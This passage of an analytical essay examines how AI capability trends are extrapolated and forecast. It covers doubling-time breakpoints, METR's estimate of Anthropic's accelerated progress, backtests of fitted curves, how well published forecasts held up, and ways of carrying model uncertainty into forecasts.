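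Still, noise probably doesn't explain everything. Two models from different companies beat the trend, and both also did well on AISI's cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed the first range, a 32-step attack on a corporate network, in 6 of 10 attempts and was the first model to complete the second range, in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed the first range in 3 of 10. The newer version of Mythos Preview also did better than the one AISI had tested before, so performance can improve between releases, and a chart based on release dates would not show that gain.

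AISI wrote that the two models might be an isolated break or part of a new, faster trend. It does not treat its exponential curve as a prediction, and it added that the evidence doesn't show when AI will reach any particular threshold. A revised doubling time would have been guesswork, because the best models had already passed almost all of the test.

The latest British evidence is a test result, not a new doubling time. On 1 December 2026 the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the publication was prompted by AISI's finding that two models had solved its hardest range, which contains no deliberately planted flaw. "Step change" suggests a jump, but all-or-nothing results can jump while skill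 improves steadily, so a pass on a test that no model had passed before is compatible with any of the explanations.

### Start dates that act as breakpoints

An analyst can also introduce a break into a trend by choosing where the data begin, without explicitly fitting the break. Lyptus Research's study of hacking tasks got two doubling times this way, 9.8 months using data since 2019 and 5.7 months using data since 2024.

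The doubling times of 9.8 and 5.7 months come from overlapping data, so they can't both be the pace of a steady trend. According to The Decoder, the horizon grew from 30 seconds for GPT-2 to roughly three hours for GPT-5.3 Codex and Opus 4.6, which is about 8.5 doublings in seven years. If horizons have doubled every 5.7 months since the start of 2024, more than four of those doublings came in the last two years or so, and the other four took almost five years, at about 14 months each. On this reading, the 9.8-month figure is an average over a slow period and a fast one, and doesn't match the pace of either.

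The faster line may be out of date too. 4o4-ai's *Import AI 452*, a summary of Jack Clark's newsletter, reports that the study's two newest models are above both trend lines. A forecaster could fit a line to data that starts even later, but each later start leaves fewer models to fit, and eventually a jump in the last two or three determines the slope.

Changing the test conditions can produce a jump even if the models stay the same. Lyptus gave models two million tokens for each task. When it allowed ten million, the horizon of GPT-5.3 Codex rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, which is 1.8 doublings, or ten months of progress at the faster pace. A team that raised its token budget this way between two rounds of testing would see a jump of that size.

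Combining results from different studies is riskier still. A forerunner of Lyptus's work, Sean Peters's *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (2025), gave the best models of June 2025 a 50 percent horizon of 6 minutes. Plotting that figure alongside Lyptus's three hours would show five doublings in about eight months. Most of that jump probably comes from differences in method. Peters gave each model a single attempt, relied heavily on AI to estimate human times, and took all the longer tasks from hacking competitions, while Lyptus used 291 tasks and ten professional experts. Yet Peters had estimated a doubling time of roughly five months, close to Lyptus's 5.7, so the slope changed much less than the level when the method changed.

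### Anthropic's pace since October 2025

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is the most detailed attempt so far to measure a change of pace inside a company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

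The published estimate uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that AECI has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The interval reflects the uncertainty within only one analysis, so the range across analyses is the better guide to how uncertain the estimate is. The lower end of that range is close to 1, which would mean no change in pace.

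METR removed one source of false breaks. On a chart of public releases alone, a company appears to speed up if it starts releasing its models sooner after finishing them. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR could instead date a model by the day most Anthropic employees got access to it, which puts unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones.

METR guesses that perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration is due to AI doing research work, but calls that judgment substantially uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. It also says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

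The distinction between a one-off jump and a lasting change of pace also matters for Anthropic's threshold of two years of progress in one. A jump that added a year of progress to a normal year's would meet the threshold once, while a doubled pace would meet it every year. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

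### A jump plus a smaller change of slope

Mythos models are larger than Opus models, previously Anthropic's largest, so a jump in capabilities would be no surprise. Mowshowitz grants that the public models alone leave room to argue that Mythos was a one-off jump and the pace otherwise stayed the same. He thinks the unreleased models in METR's data rule that out. Adding recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to 1.9.

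This is a good argument that a one-off jump isn't the whole explanation. A one-off gain adds a fixed amount to the progress made since October 2025, so it raises the average pace by less with each passing month. If the old pace had resumed after Mythos, the estimated pace should have fallen as later models were added.

This argument is weaker against a mixture of a jump and a faster pace. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart several ways and agrees that a jump alone doesn't fit. But a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one matches the data quite well. Allowing ten weeks for researchers to learn to use the new model raises the figure to 1.69. dprkay suspects that the pace has doubled, but only recently, and that for much of 2026 it was about one and a half times the old one.

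This dispute makes a fairly small difference to a forecast. METR's faster trend is about 29 AECI points a year, which implies that the old trend was about 15. Starting from the same old trend, dprkay's slope would be about 25 points a year.

| Explanation | Points gained in the next year | Time to gain 50 points |
|---|---|---|
| Jump, then the old slope | 15 | 3.3 years |
| Jump, then 1.63 times the old slope | 25 | 2.0 years |
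| New slope, 1.9 times the old one | 29 | 1.7 years |

At 50 points, the mixture is only four months behind METR's estimate, while the pure jump, which both sides reject, is more than a year and a half behind. Noise could still undermine both sides' views. dprkay notes that the error bars are very large and that the pattern may match people's prior expectations by chance.

### Reasoning training that arrived late

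A different objection accepts that the slope changed but disputes why. A comment on METR's report in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* starts from the 2024 break in Epoch's index, when reasoning models arrived and the slope roughly doubled. nostalgebraist points out that this speed-up occurred mainly in OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed nothing like it that year, but their slope appears to have doubled just as suddenly in late 2025, with roughly straight lines before and after.

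Each company seems to have sped up once, by about a factor of two, at different times. If AI labour had produced a second acceleration on top of the first, the best models overall should now be improving about four times as fast as before 2024. The simplest explanation, nostalgebraist suggests, is that Anthropic got the gain from large-scale reasoning training a year later than OpenAI did. Matheus Popst argues on the Alignment Forum that Epoch's index sped up at least 18 months before AI tools could code well enough to help researchers much, so companies may be temporarily scaling up methods that started from a very small share of their budgets. *METR Time Horizons* predicted a return to slower growth for the same reason.

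One of METR's own results fits this account. When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell from 1.9 to 1.4, as would be expected if the rest of the industry had already accelerated during METR's baseline period. METR offers two other possible explanations, that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models or that the company tunes its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do. The choice of index may matter too. According to Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, outsiders believed Mythos was on trend on Epoch's index when it appeared, but Anthropic's index made that less clear. Todd suggests that the two indices may differ in how much they reflect mathematics as opposed to agentic coding.

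Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted text, comes closest to a reply. In Cotra's summary, the pace may have begun to rise for a mix of reasons, but AI is probably the main reason it is still high. METR's grounds for this are redacted. However, dprkay notes that one Anthropic researcher whom METR quotes favoured an explanation other than AI, and that Anthropic redacted the explanation.

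On the public evidence, late reasoning training explains the start of Anthropic's break at least as well as AI labour does, and METR partly concedes this for late 2025. It less clearly explains why the pace was still increasing in the autumn of 2026, if dprkay is right that it was. If the gain came from reasoning training, Anthropic's slope should stay where it is or fall as that training takes up more of the budget. If AI labour is the cause, the slope could rise again, and OpenAI's could break a second time. The bend in OpenAI's pretraining loss in February 2026 might be such a break, but catch-up could also explain it.

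Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, accepts the acceleration but disputes how much of it is due to AI. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but researchers also need compute for experiments. If AI helps them produce more ideas, the company has a strong reason to buy more compute to test those ideas. Tadepalli uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which progress in software is proportional to labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45. With compute for experiments held constant, doubling the pace of software progress takes 3.5 times as much labour. If that compute also doubles, it takes only twice as much labour. Tadepalli estimates that AI's share of the speed-up falls below 50 percent when the extra compute is counted.

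A lower share for AI makes a lasting change of pace less certain, because compute for experiments, like compute for reinforcement learning, can't grow faster than a company's total compute for long.

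## How well curves and published forecasts have predicted later results

A forecaster can backtest a curve by fitting it to earlier results and comparing its predictions with the latest results, which are left out of the fit. Published forecasts are a stricter test because nobody can adjust them afterwards. By late 2026, enough of them had come due to be scored.

### Why a close fit is a poor guide

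Curves with more constants fit old data more closely, partly because they bend to follow the noise, and those bends continue into the forecast. In an invented example, an index measures one new model every six months, giving scores of 101, 104, 112, 120, 123 and 131. They scatter around a straight line that rises 6 points per model. An analyst who has seen only the first four fits a straight line and a quadratic, which adds one constant for curvature.

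| Curve | Squared error on the first four models | Prediction for the fifth (actual 123) | Prediction for the sixth (actual 131) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 7.5 | 125.5 | 132 |
| Quadratic | 1.25 | 131.8 | 145.8 |

The quadratic has a sixth of the line's squared error on the first four models, but it misses the fifth model's score by almost 15 points, while the line misses by 1. If the analyst refits the quadratic to all five scores, its best curvature is zero, so it becomes the same line as the linear fit.

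In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested equations for how the cost of a technology falls. One equation, from the economist William Nordhaus, combined the passage of time with the amount produced so far. It fitted past costs well but made large and inconsistent errors in predicting later ones, so they dropped it from their comparison.

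Ge and colleagues had too few AI models to hold any back for testing, and their best-fitting sigmoid soon failed to predict new results. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, cite several studies in which error bands were too narrow when based on how far a curve missed the data it was fitted to. They add that testing on later data matters most when the equation is wrong, which they expect for anything as complicated as technological progress.

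Cross-validation means hiding part of the data and predicting it from the rest. If the hidden part is chosen at random, the test is too easy to show how well a curve forecasts, because results from before and after each hidden point help to predict it. Ho and colleagues compared their two link functions this way, so their comparison gives little evidence of how well either would predict the results of next year's models.

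Expanding-window cross-validation copies the forecaster's real situation:

1. Choose a cutoff date early in the record.
2. Fit every candidate curve to the results before that date.
3. Predict the results that came later, up to a set distance such as six months, and record the errors.
4. Move the cutoff forward by one model and repeat.
5. Average each curve's errors over all the cutoffs.

The usual score is the root mean square error, which squares the errors, averages them and takes the square root, so one large miss counts for more than several small ones.

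### Eight curves and four measures

Epoch AI ran this test in April 2026 on four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's 50 percent time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML. A straight line fitted to the logarithm of the time horizon means that the horizon itself grows exponentially, and every other curve likewise means faster growth in the horizon than its name suggests.

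| Curve | Equation | Meaning for a time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + b·t | Constant doubling time |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | Two constant doubling times, with a possible jump |
| Piecewise line | One line, or two if BIC favours a breakpoint | Doubling time may change once |
| Log-augmented line | a + t·(b + c·ln t) | Doubling time shrinks slowly |
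| Quadratic | a + b·t + c·t² | Growth rate rises by a fixed amount each year |
| Power law | a + b·(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Doubling time shrinks |
| Exponential | a + b·e^(c·t) | Double exponential |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Infinite at t₀ |

The earliest cutoff ranged from January 2024 for time horizons to January 2025 for WeirdML. Epoch measured errors at several distances but decided beforehand to treat six months as the main one, so it couldn't later pick the distance with the neatest result.

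The reasoning split predicted best on the first three measures, but a single straight line was best on WeirdML. Epoch suggests that WeirdML didn't show the speed-up because it gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training hasn't focused on. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which makes a break hard to detect. The three measures that did show a speed-up focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and companies can easily train models.

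The winning margin was small. Epoch repeated the ranking, leaving out one observation at a time, and counted a curve among the best if it beat the overall winner in at least 5 percent of these trials. Several accelerating curves also did well on each of the three measures, and Epoch concludes that it can't determine a precise growth rate. The broad conclusions stayed the same when Epoch prepared the data in four ways, for instance by using only the companies' main numbered releases.

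These results are stronger evidence for a break in 2024 than for any particular curve in the years ahead. Nobody could have fitted a line to reasoning models in June 2024, because none had been released yet. Analysts included the split in the comparison because they already knew about the break. Successive windows also share most of their data and often test the same models, so a long list of errors provides far less independent evidence than it seems to.

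Six months is also too short to distinguish the most important curves. *AI 2027* relied on a curve in which each doubling of the horizon takes 10 percent less time than the last. If horizons now double every four months, that curve and an exponential differ by only about 3 percent after six months. Epoch's eight curves did not include the *AI 2027* curve. They included a hyperbola, but it describes the logarithm of the horizon and climbs even faster as it nears the date when it becomes infinite.

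### Longer records from other technologies

AI has no record long enough for a ten-year backtest, but older technologies do. Nagy and colleagues gathered yearly costs and production figures for 62 of them, from transistors to beer, over periods of 10 to 39 years. They fitted six laws to the data before each year and scored them on the years after it. Two of the laws are well known:

- Moore's law, in its general form: c = A·e^(−m·t), so cost c falls exponentially with time.
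- Wright's law: c = B·x^(−w), so cost is a power law in x, the total amount produced so far.

Wright's law produced the best forecasts, but Moore's law did almost as well because production usually grew exponentially. If cumulative production x grows as e^(g·t), Wright's law gives a unit cost of c = B·e^(−w·g·t), which is Moore's law with m = w·g. For the same reason, backtests of AI forecasts cannot distinguish a power law in compute from an exponential in time while training compute grows at a steady rate.

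Nagy and colleagues found that forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws. But they compared only laws that describe steady decline, not a sigmoid with a ceiling or a hyperbola, so this doesn't show that the choice of curve hardly matters. Errors were also larger for forecasts further into the future. Moore's law, fitted to data up to 2009, gave a forecast of 6 cents per kilowatt-hour for electricity from home solar panels in 2020, with an expected error of a factor of two in either direction. For 2030, the forecast was 2 cents, with an expected error of a factor of about five.

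A later study of the same two laws, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found that their forecasts are usually wrong in the same direction and by similar amounts. Two curves fitted to the same history can therefore give similar forecasts that are both wrong.

Farmer and Lafond changed the treatment of noise instead of the curve. With y as the logarithm of cost, their model is:

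y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Here μ is the average yearly change and n is a random shock. Each shock permanently shifts the series, so the forecast starts from the latest observation rather than the fitted line. An AI model that beats the trend therefore counts as a jump, as described in the last section, whereas fitting a line treats most of the surprise as noise. Across 53 technologies, this method gave more accurate forecasts on average than a fitted line, especially over short periods.

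If the yearly shocks are independent with variance K² and the forecaster has m past yearly changes, the expected squared error τ years ahead is K²·(τ + τ²/m). The first term comes from future shocks and the second from error in the estimated slope. With seven years of data, roughly the length of METR's record, the typical error of a seven-year forecast is 3.5 times that of a one-year forecast, even if the equation is right.

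Forecasts for technologies other than AI have sometimes held up well. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of the field, describes an exponential fitted to transistor counts from 1970 to 2014 whose error band contained all the counts for the next four years. But it also describes a study of six energy technologies in which both expert judgment and fitted curves tended to predict slower cost reductions than occurred, so AI forecasters are not the only ones who have been too cautious.

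### Six routes to a benchmark score

In February 2025, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues backtested six methods of forecasting the scores of the best AI models. Each starts from either release date or training compute. The direct methods use a sigmoid to predict the score from that input. The others first use a straight line to predict a measure of general ability, then use a sigmoid to convert ability into a score. The ability measure is either PC-1, the main combination of benchmark scores in Ruan and colleagues' method, or Elo, a rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one.

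The team sorted 38 models by release date into four groups of about equal size. For each of six benchmarks, it fitted each route to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. The table gives the typical error for the best models, in percentage points.

| Route | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
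| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date probably did well because it reflects better methods as well as bigger training runs. But each group contained few leading models, and some test windows lasted only two months, so the gap between 8.2 and 9.5 points means little. For their own forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues predicted Elo from release date and then benchmark scores from Elo, because nearly every leading public model had an Elo rating.

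The team made two kinds of forecast. The low-elicitation forecast assumed a simple agent program with a few tools. The high-elicitation forecast also used the best published results, which often came from programs built for the particular benchmark. Elicitation made a large difference on SWE-Bench Verified, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33 percent of the problems with the team's simple program and 62 percent with the best public one.

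### The forecasts for the start of 2026

Over the same period, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast AI results for the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI, 421 took part, most of them early in their careers, and half expected AI to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. The table compares the survey's median answers with the fitted forecasts for January 2026. The fitted forecasts are the high-elicitation ones, except for RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, which had no high-elicitation data.

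| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Fitted forecast | Survey median | Best score at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 55% (72% after o3) | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after o3) | | 40% | 40.7% |

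The low-elicitation forecasts were 54 percent for SWE-Bench Verified and 55 percent for Cybench. Comparing them with the best published scores isn't a fair test, because a fair test would require running the team's simple program on the newer models.

On SWE-Bench Verified, the fitted forecast was 6 points too high, less than its typical error in the backtest. Part of the error may come from the assumed ceiling, which Pimpale's team set at 100 percent. Analyses that Epoch mentions suggest that 5 to 10 percent of the problems are faulty, so the true ceiling may be 90 to 95 percent. Scaling the forecast down to that ceiling gives 78 to 83 percent, a range that includes the result. A full refit would probably lower the forecast less, because the other constants would shift to keep the curve close to the earlier scores. The survey forecast was also too high, partly because some people expected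 scores to rise quickly along the steep part of an S-curve.

The fitted forecast for Cybench was 16 points too low, most likely because of weak elicitation. When the team made its forecast, few people had tried to build good agents for Cybench, so the best public results understated what models could do. That also explains why the team's high and low forecasts for Cybench were only 11 points apart, compared with 33 for SWE-Bench Verified. The survey respondents made a similar error for different reasons. Some ignored the existing trend and thought the tasks were hard, and many expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores.

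The largest miss was on RE-Bench, where the fitted curve predicted slow progress from 0.60 but the best score almost doubled, to 1.13. That score comes from a test of Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven tasks, but even zeros on the other two would leave an average of 0.81. The team assumed a maximum average of 1.67, while Epoch's figures for each task give 1.82. This difference doesn't explain the miss, because using the higher ceiling with the same early growth raises the forecast only to about 0.76.

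The slope is a better explanation. The team fitted its curves almost entirely to models from before reasoning training, and warned that this new kind of training might make its forecasts too slow. It also noted that METR had put little effort into elicitation on RE-Bench. Survey respondents knew about o3, and their median forecast was nearly exact. The fitted forecast's 95 percent interval for reaching a score of 1 did include the outcome, but it ran from August 2025 to May 2033, which is so wide that it is of little use to anyone planning safeguards.

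The problem with OSWorld was the benchmark itself. Its maintainers changed most of the tasks in July 2025, so the year-end score is not from quite the same test that people had forecast.

About a third of the respondents also gave valid 80 percent intervals. On each of the five benchmarks, between 70 and 87 percent of those intervals contained the result, with an average of 81 percent. The intervals look well calibrated, but the evidence is limited because all the intervals for a benchmark were tested against the same outcome, and all five outcomes depended on the same year's progress.

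### Forecasts of risk levels

Respondents to the same survey also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings during 2025, a question more closely related to danger. The company's 2023 framework had four levels, from low to critical.

| Risk area | Change in question | Median probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
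| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | OpenAI dropped the category |

The Brier score, a common measure for such answers, is the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no, so lower is better. The three median forecasts with known outcomes scored 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 that answering 50 percent to every question would have scored. Three questions are too few to prove much, but the people who forecast several benchmarks well showed no comparable skill here.

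Respondents were furthest off on the biological and chemical rating. Many argued that models would struggle to invent truly new threats, and Epoch thinks they were right. But the definition also covered models that give someone with basic training meaningful help in creating a known kind of threat, and respondents underestimated how soon models would do this. The error came from misjudging what models could already do for a novice, which none of the survey's five benchmarks measured, and not from a fitted curve.

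### A horizon forecast that lasted two months

On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast that the best 50 percent time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. Cotra started from Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon of about five hours. Extending the trend since 2019 gave slightly less than 20 hours, and Cotra added a few more because progress might have sped up.

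By early March, METR had estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, and Cotra called the forecast much too conservative. The new estimate was very uncertain, but the results on individual tasks also suggested that the forecast was too low. Of 19 software tasks that take people more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time. Cotra now guessed that time horizons would pass 100 hours by December.

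Both guesses fit an exponential. The next table starts from five hours in late November 2025 and applies the three doubling times that METR published in January, each based on a different range of models.

| Models used | Doubling time | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 20 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 40 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 108 hours |

The error here came from the parameter, which depended on where the data was chosen to begin. In results from November, the best models complete tasks that take people about a working week, which is closest to the middle row. These results are near Cotra's original 80th percentile and suggest that the March guess was somewhat high. The comparison is rough because METR's new tasks include more open-ended work than the set Cotra had in mind.

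Cotra had also made ten forecasts about specific feats, giving five an 80 percent chance of happening in 2026 and five a 20 percent chance. Together they imply about five successes by the end of December. By mid-August, according to Planned Obsolescence (2026), Cotra's blog, models had clearly managed two, finishing a Pokémon game and solving the hardest problem at the International Mathematical Olympiad. They had arguably managed two more, but none had come close to organising a wedding. Cotra estimated that models were reaching milestones 30 to 50 percent faster than predicted, with mathematics well ahead and logistics roughly on schedule. These assessments involve a good deal of judgment, some of which Cotra delegated to AI models.

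### Grading *AI 2027* and the model that followed

*AI 2027* based its forecast partly on doublings that each take less time than the last. AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, has graded its pace several times. A grade of 1 means that events are on schedule, and 0.5 means that progress is half as fast as the scenario depicted. In early 2026, the group put the overall pace at about 0.65.

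That number depends heavily on how the authors combined the results. Averaging by category gave 0.58 to 0.66, while averaging the individual predictions gave 0.75, and their median was 0.84. The authors preferred categories because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which they consider less informative than direct signs of capability. For METR's 80 percent time horizon, the pace was 1.04 when compared with a central run of the original model and 0.66 when compared with the graph that the group first circulated, which contained an error. The apparent shortfall on this measure therefore came from the error in the graph.

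SWE-Bench Verified was one of the clearest misses. In the scenario, scores rose from 72 to 85 percent by the middle of 2025, but the best model reached only 74.5 percent. As with the forecasts for the end of that year, people expected too much improvement on a test that was already close to its ceiling.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, raised the grade to between 0.7 and 0.9. They also report removing older predictions, including the benchmark forecasts for mid-2025, so some of the improvement may come from grading a different list. The scenario does far worse on other measures. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that its 80 percent horizons are more than a hundred times as long as those OpenAI and Google found in their internal work.

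In the August update, the group also made new forecasts of when AI would automate coding. It used three methods, based on time horizons, on how much AI speeds up programmers, and on company revenue. The resulting dates were close together, and the group took this as a "somewhat encouraging sign" that its forecasts were robust.

Less than three months later, METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed and that AI might account for 80 percent of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred from these estimates that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4 percent chance to a speed-up that large by November. On this measure, progress was five months ahead of *AI 2027*, although in February the group had judged AI's contribution to research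 to be behind schedule. The three methods had agreed with one another, but none predicted the speed-up, much as Moore's law and Wright's law tend to be wrong at the same time.

The model's apparent failure may be due as much to the 1.7-fold estimate of AI's contribution as to the model itself, because nobody measured that contribution directly. METR's reasonable analyses gave total speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9, and the 80 percent share credited to AI is a guess. If AI deserves half the credit for a 1.9-fold speed-up, its contribution is about 1.45, which would have been less unlikely under the model. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks people are revising their forecasts too quickly, and again points to computing power for experiments.

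Lifland and colleagues explored changes to the model's constants and structure but reached no firm conclusion about what had gone wrong. They also kept the existing model and looked only at simulated histories that match the 1.7. Half of these reach a superhuman AI researcher, a system that a company would prefer to a team of the best human researchers, by February 2027. That date comes from a small share of the simulations, in a model that gave the present situation a very low probability, so it deserves less confidence than the model's ordinary outputs.

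### Which forecasts people score

Most of the forecasts that have missed so far predicted slower progress than occurred, and longer-range forecasts of AI show the same pattern. In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 169 people, some experts in the subject and others superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting world events). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned to outcomes that later happened.

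| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Over all 38 questions with known answers, including those on climate and weapons, individual forecasters did not beat a rule that extended the current trend or one that predicted no change. The group's median did much better than a typical individual but still did not beat the trend rule. These results give only limited support to extrapolating curves, because many questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The forecasters were not cautious about technology in general, since they expected faster progress in green hydrogen and carbon capture than occurred.

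In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts from the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, while AI company leaders slightly overestimated it. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to need until about 2054 to solve a problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, but Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

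One of Todd's own forecasts was that models would score 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and they reached 94 percent by September. Todd blames two mistakes. The first was assuming a rate of progress between the slower trend before 2024 and the faster one after it, when progress stayed on the faster trend. The second was thinking in percentage points, when a rise from 2 to 4 percent represents about as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20.

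A forecast that avoided both mistakes would still have been too low. A logistic curve through FrontierMath scores of 24 percent at the start of 2025 and 40.7 percent at the end of that year gives about 55 percent for September 2026. Epoch's own tests gave o3 a lower score of 18.7 percent, and starting the curve there raises the projection only to about 61 percent. Progress on this test sped up in 2026, which no curve fitted to the earlier scores would have predicted.

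AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks twelve prominent public predictions, five of which had outcomes by August. Four of those five had failed, mostly because they predicted too much, such as AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site is anonymous and its list is tiny, so it is weak evidence about forecasters in general, but it does show how much the apparent accuracy of forecasts depends on which ones are selected. Bold claims about jobs and human-level intelligence attract attention because they are extreme, while a forecasting panel mostly answers questions about benchmarks and revenue.

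Scoring forecasts before their deadlines adds a bias toward finding ones that were too slow. If a model passes a level forecast for December, the forecast immediately counts as too slow, but a forecast that was too high can't be scored as a miss until December ends. Todd scored predictions for the end of 2026 in October, and Cotra scored some of them in March and August, so both were likely to find the slow misses first. One forecast on Todd's list, a median of $225 billion for AI company revenue, may prove too high, but it can't count against Todd until the year ends.

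The misses are also not independent of one another. Pimpale's team, Todd and Cotra all gave too little weight to the faster pace that began with reasoning models in 2024. Much of the record may come from their being late to accept this one change, so counting their errors separately could overstate how consistently forecasters underestimate progress. The tournament's next questions come due in 2030 and will test the same people's forecasts over eight years.

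## Carrying uncertainty about the curve into the forecast

Several very different curves remain plausible after backtesting, so a forecaster who picks one and reports only its error band leaves out much of the uncertainty. Chatfield (1995) argued in *Model Uncertainty, Data Mining and Statistical Inference* that uncertainty about which equation is right is probably more serious than the kinds of uncertainty statisticians usually study. One result of ignoring it is prediction intervals that are too narrow, especially when analysts choose, fit and check an equation on the same data.

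Draper (1995), in *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty*, describes a simulation by Adams that shows how misleading it can be to use the data to choose a model. Adams tried 114 ways of building a regression on random data with inputs unrelated to the outcome. A valid significance test would have given an average p-value of 0.5. Every method that used the data to choose its input variables gave an average below 0.01, which analysts normally treat as strong evidence of a relationship.

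### Spread within curves and between them

Suppose a forecaster considers several curves and gives curve i a weight wᵢ, with the weights adding up to 1. If curve i is right, the quantity of interest has mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ². The law of total variance then gives the variance of the combined forecast:

variance = Σ wᵢ·σᵢ² + Σ wᵢ·(μᵢ − μ)², where μ = Σ wᵢ·μᵢ

The first sum is the average spread within the curves, which comes from noise and parameter uncertainty. The second is the spread between the curves, which comes from model-selection uncertainty. A forecaster who reports one curve sets the second sum to zero.

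Draper's main example is a set of oil price forecasts. In 1980 the Energy Modeling Forum at Stanford University assembled 43 economists and energy experts, who ran ten economic models under 12 scenarios for supply, demand and growth. Their report concentrated on a "reference" scenario, under which the models predicted an average price of about $39 a barrel for 1986. The differences between the models implied a 90 percent range of $27 to $51, but the actual price was about $13. By one estimate, governments and companies had invested $500 billion worldwide based on forecasts like this one.

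Draper then combined all 12 scenarios, giving the reference scenario a weight of 32 percent, and added an assumed prediction error for each model. The variance of the combined forecast was 895, of which 354 came from differences between scenarios, 363 from differences between models and 178 from prediction error. The 90 percent range widened to $20–$92.

Draper thinks a forecast this wide would have led people to hedge more, which is probably true. But it gave only a 1 percent chance of a price below about $14, so the actual price was lower than almost anything it allowed for. Most of the added width was on the high side because several scenarios included a sudden drop in OPEC's production capacity, and averaging over scenarios widens a forecast only toward the outcomes they cover.

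Another of Draper's examples more closely resembles extending a capability trend. The night before the space shuttle Challenger's last launch in 1986, engineers had to judge how its rubber seals would behave at a forecast temperature of 31°F. None of the 23 earlier flights had launched below 53°F. Dalal and colleagues later fitted a logistic curve to the data from those flights. At 31°F, the 90 percent confidence interval for the chance of seal erosion at any given joint ran from 50 to 100 percent.

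Draper fitted six equations instead. The five that included temperature were almost indistinguishable over the range of the earlier flights, but their average estimates for 31°F ran from 54 to 97 percent. Combining all six widened the interval to 33 to 100 percent, and differences between the equations accounted for about 30 percent of the variance. The practical conclusion was still that the launch was too dangerous.

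### Bayesian model averaging

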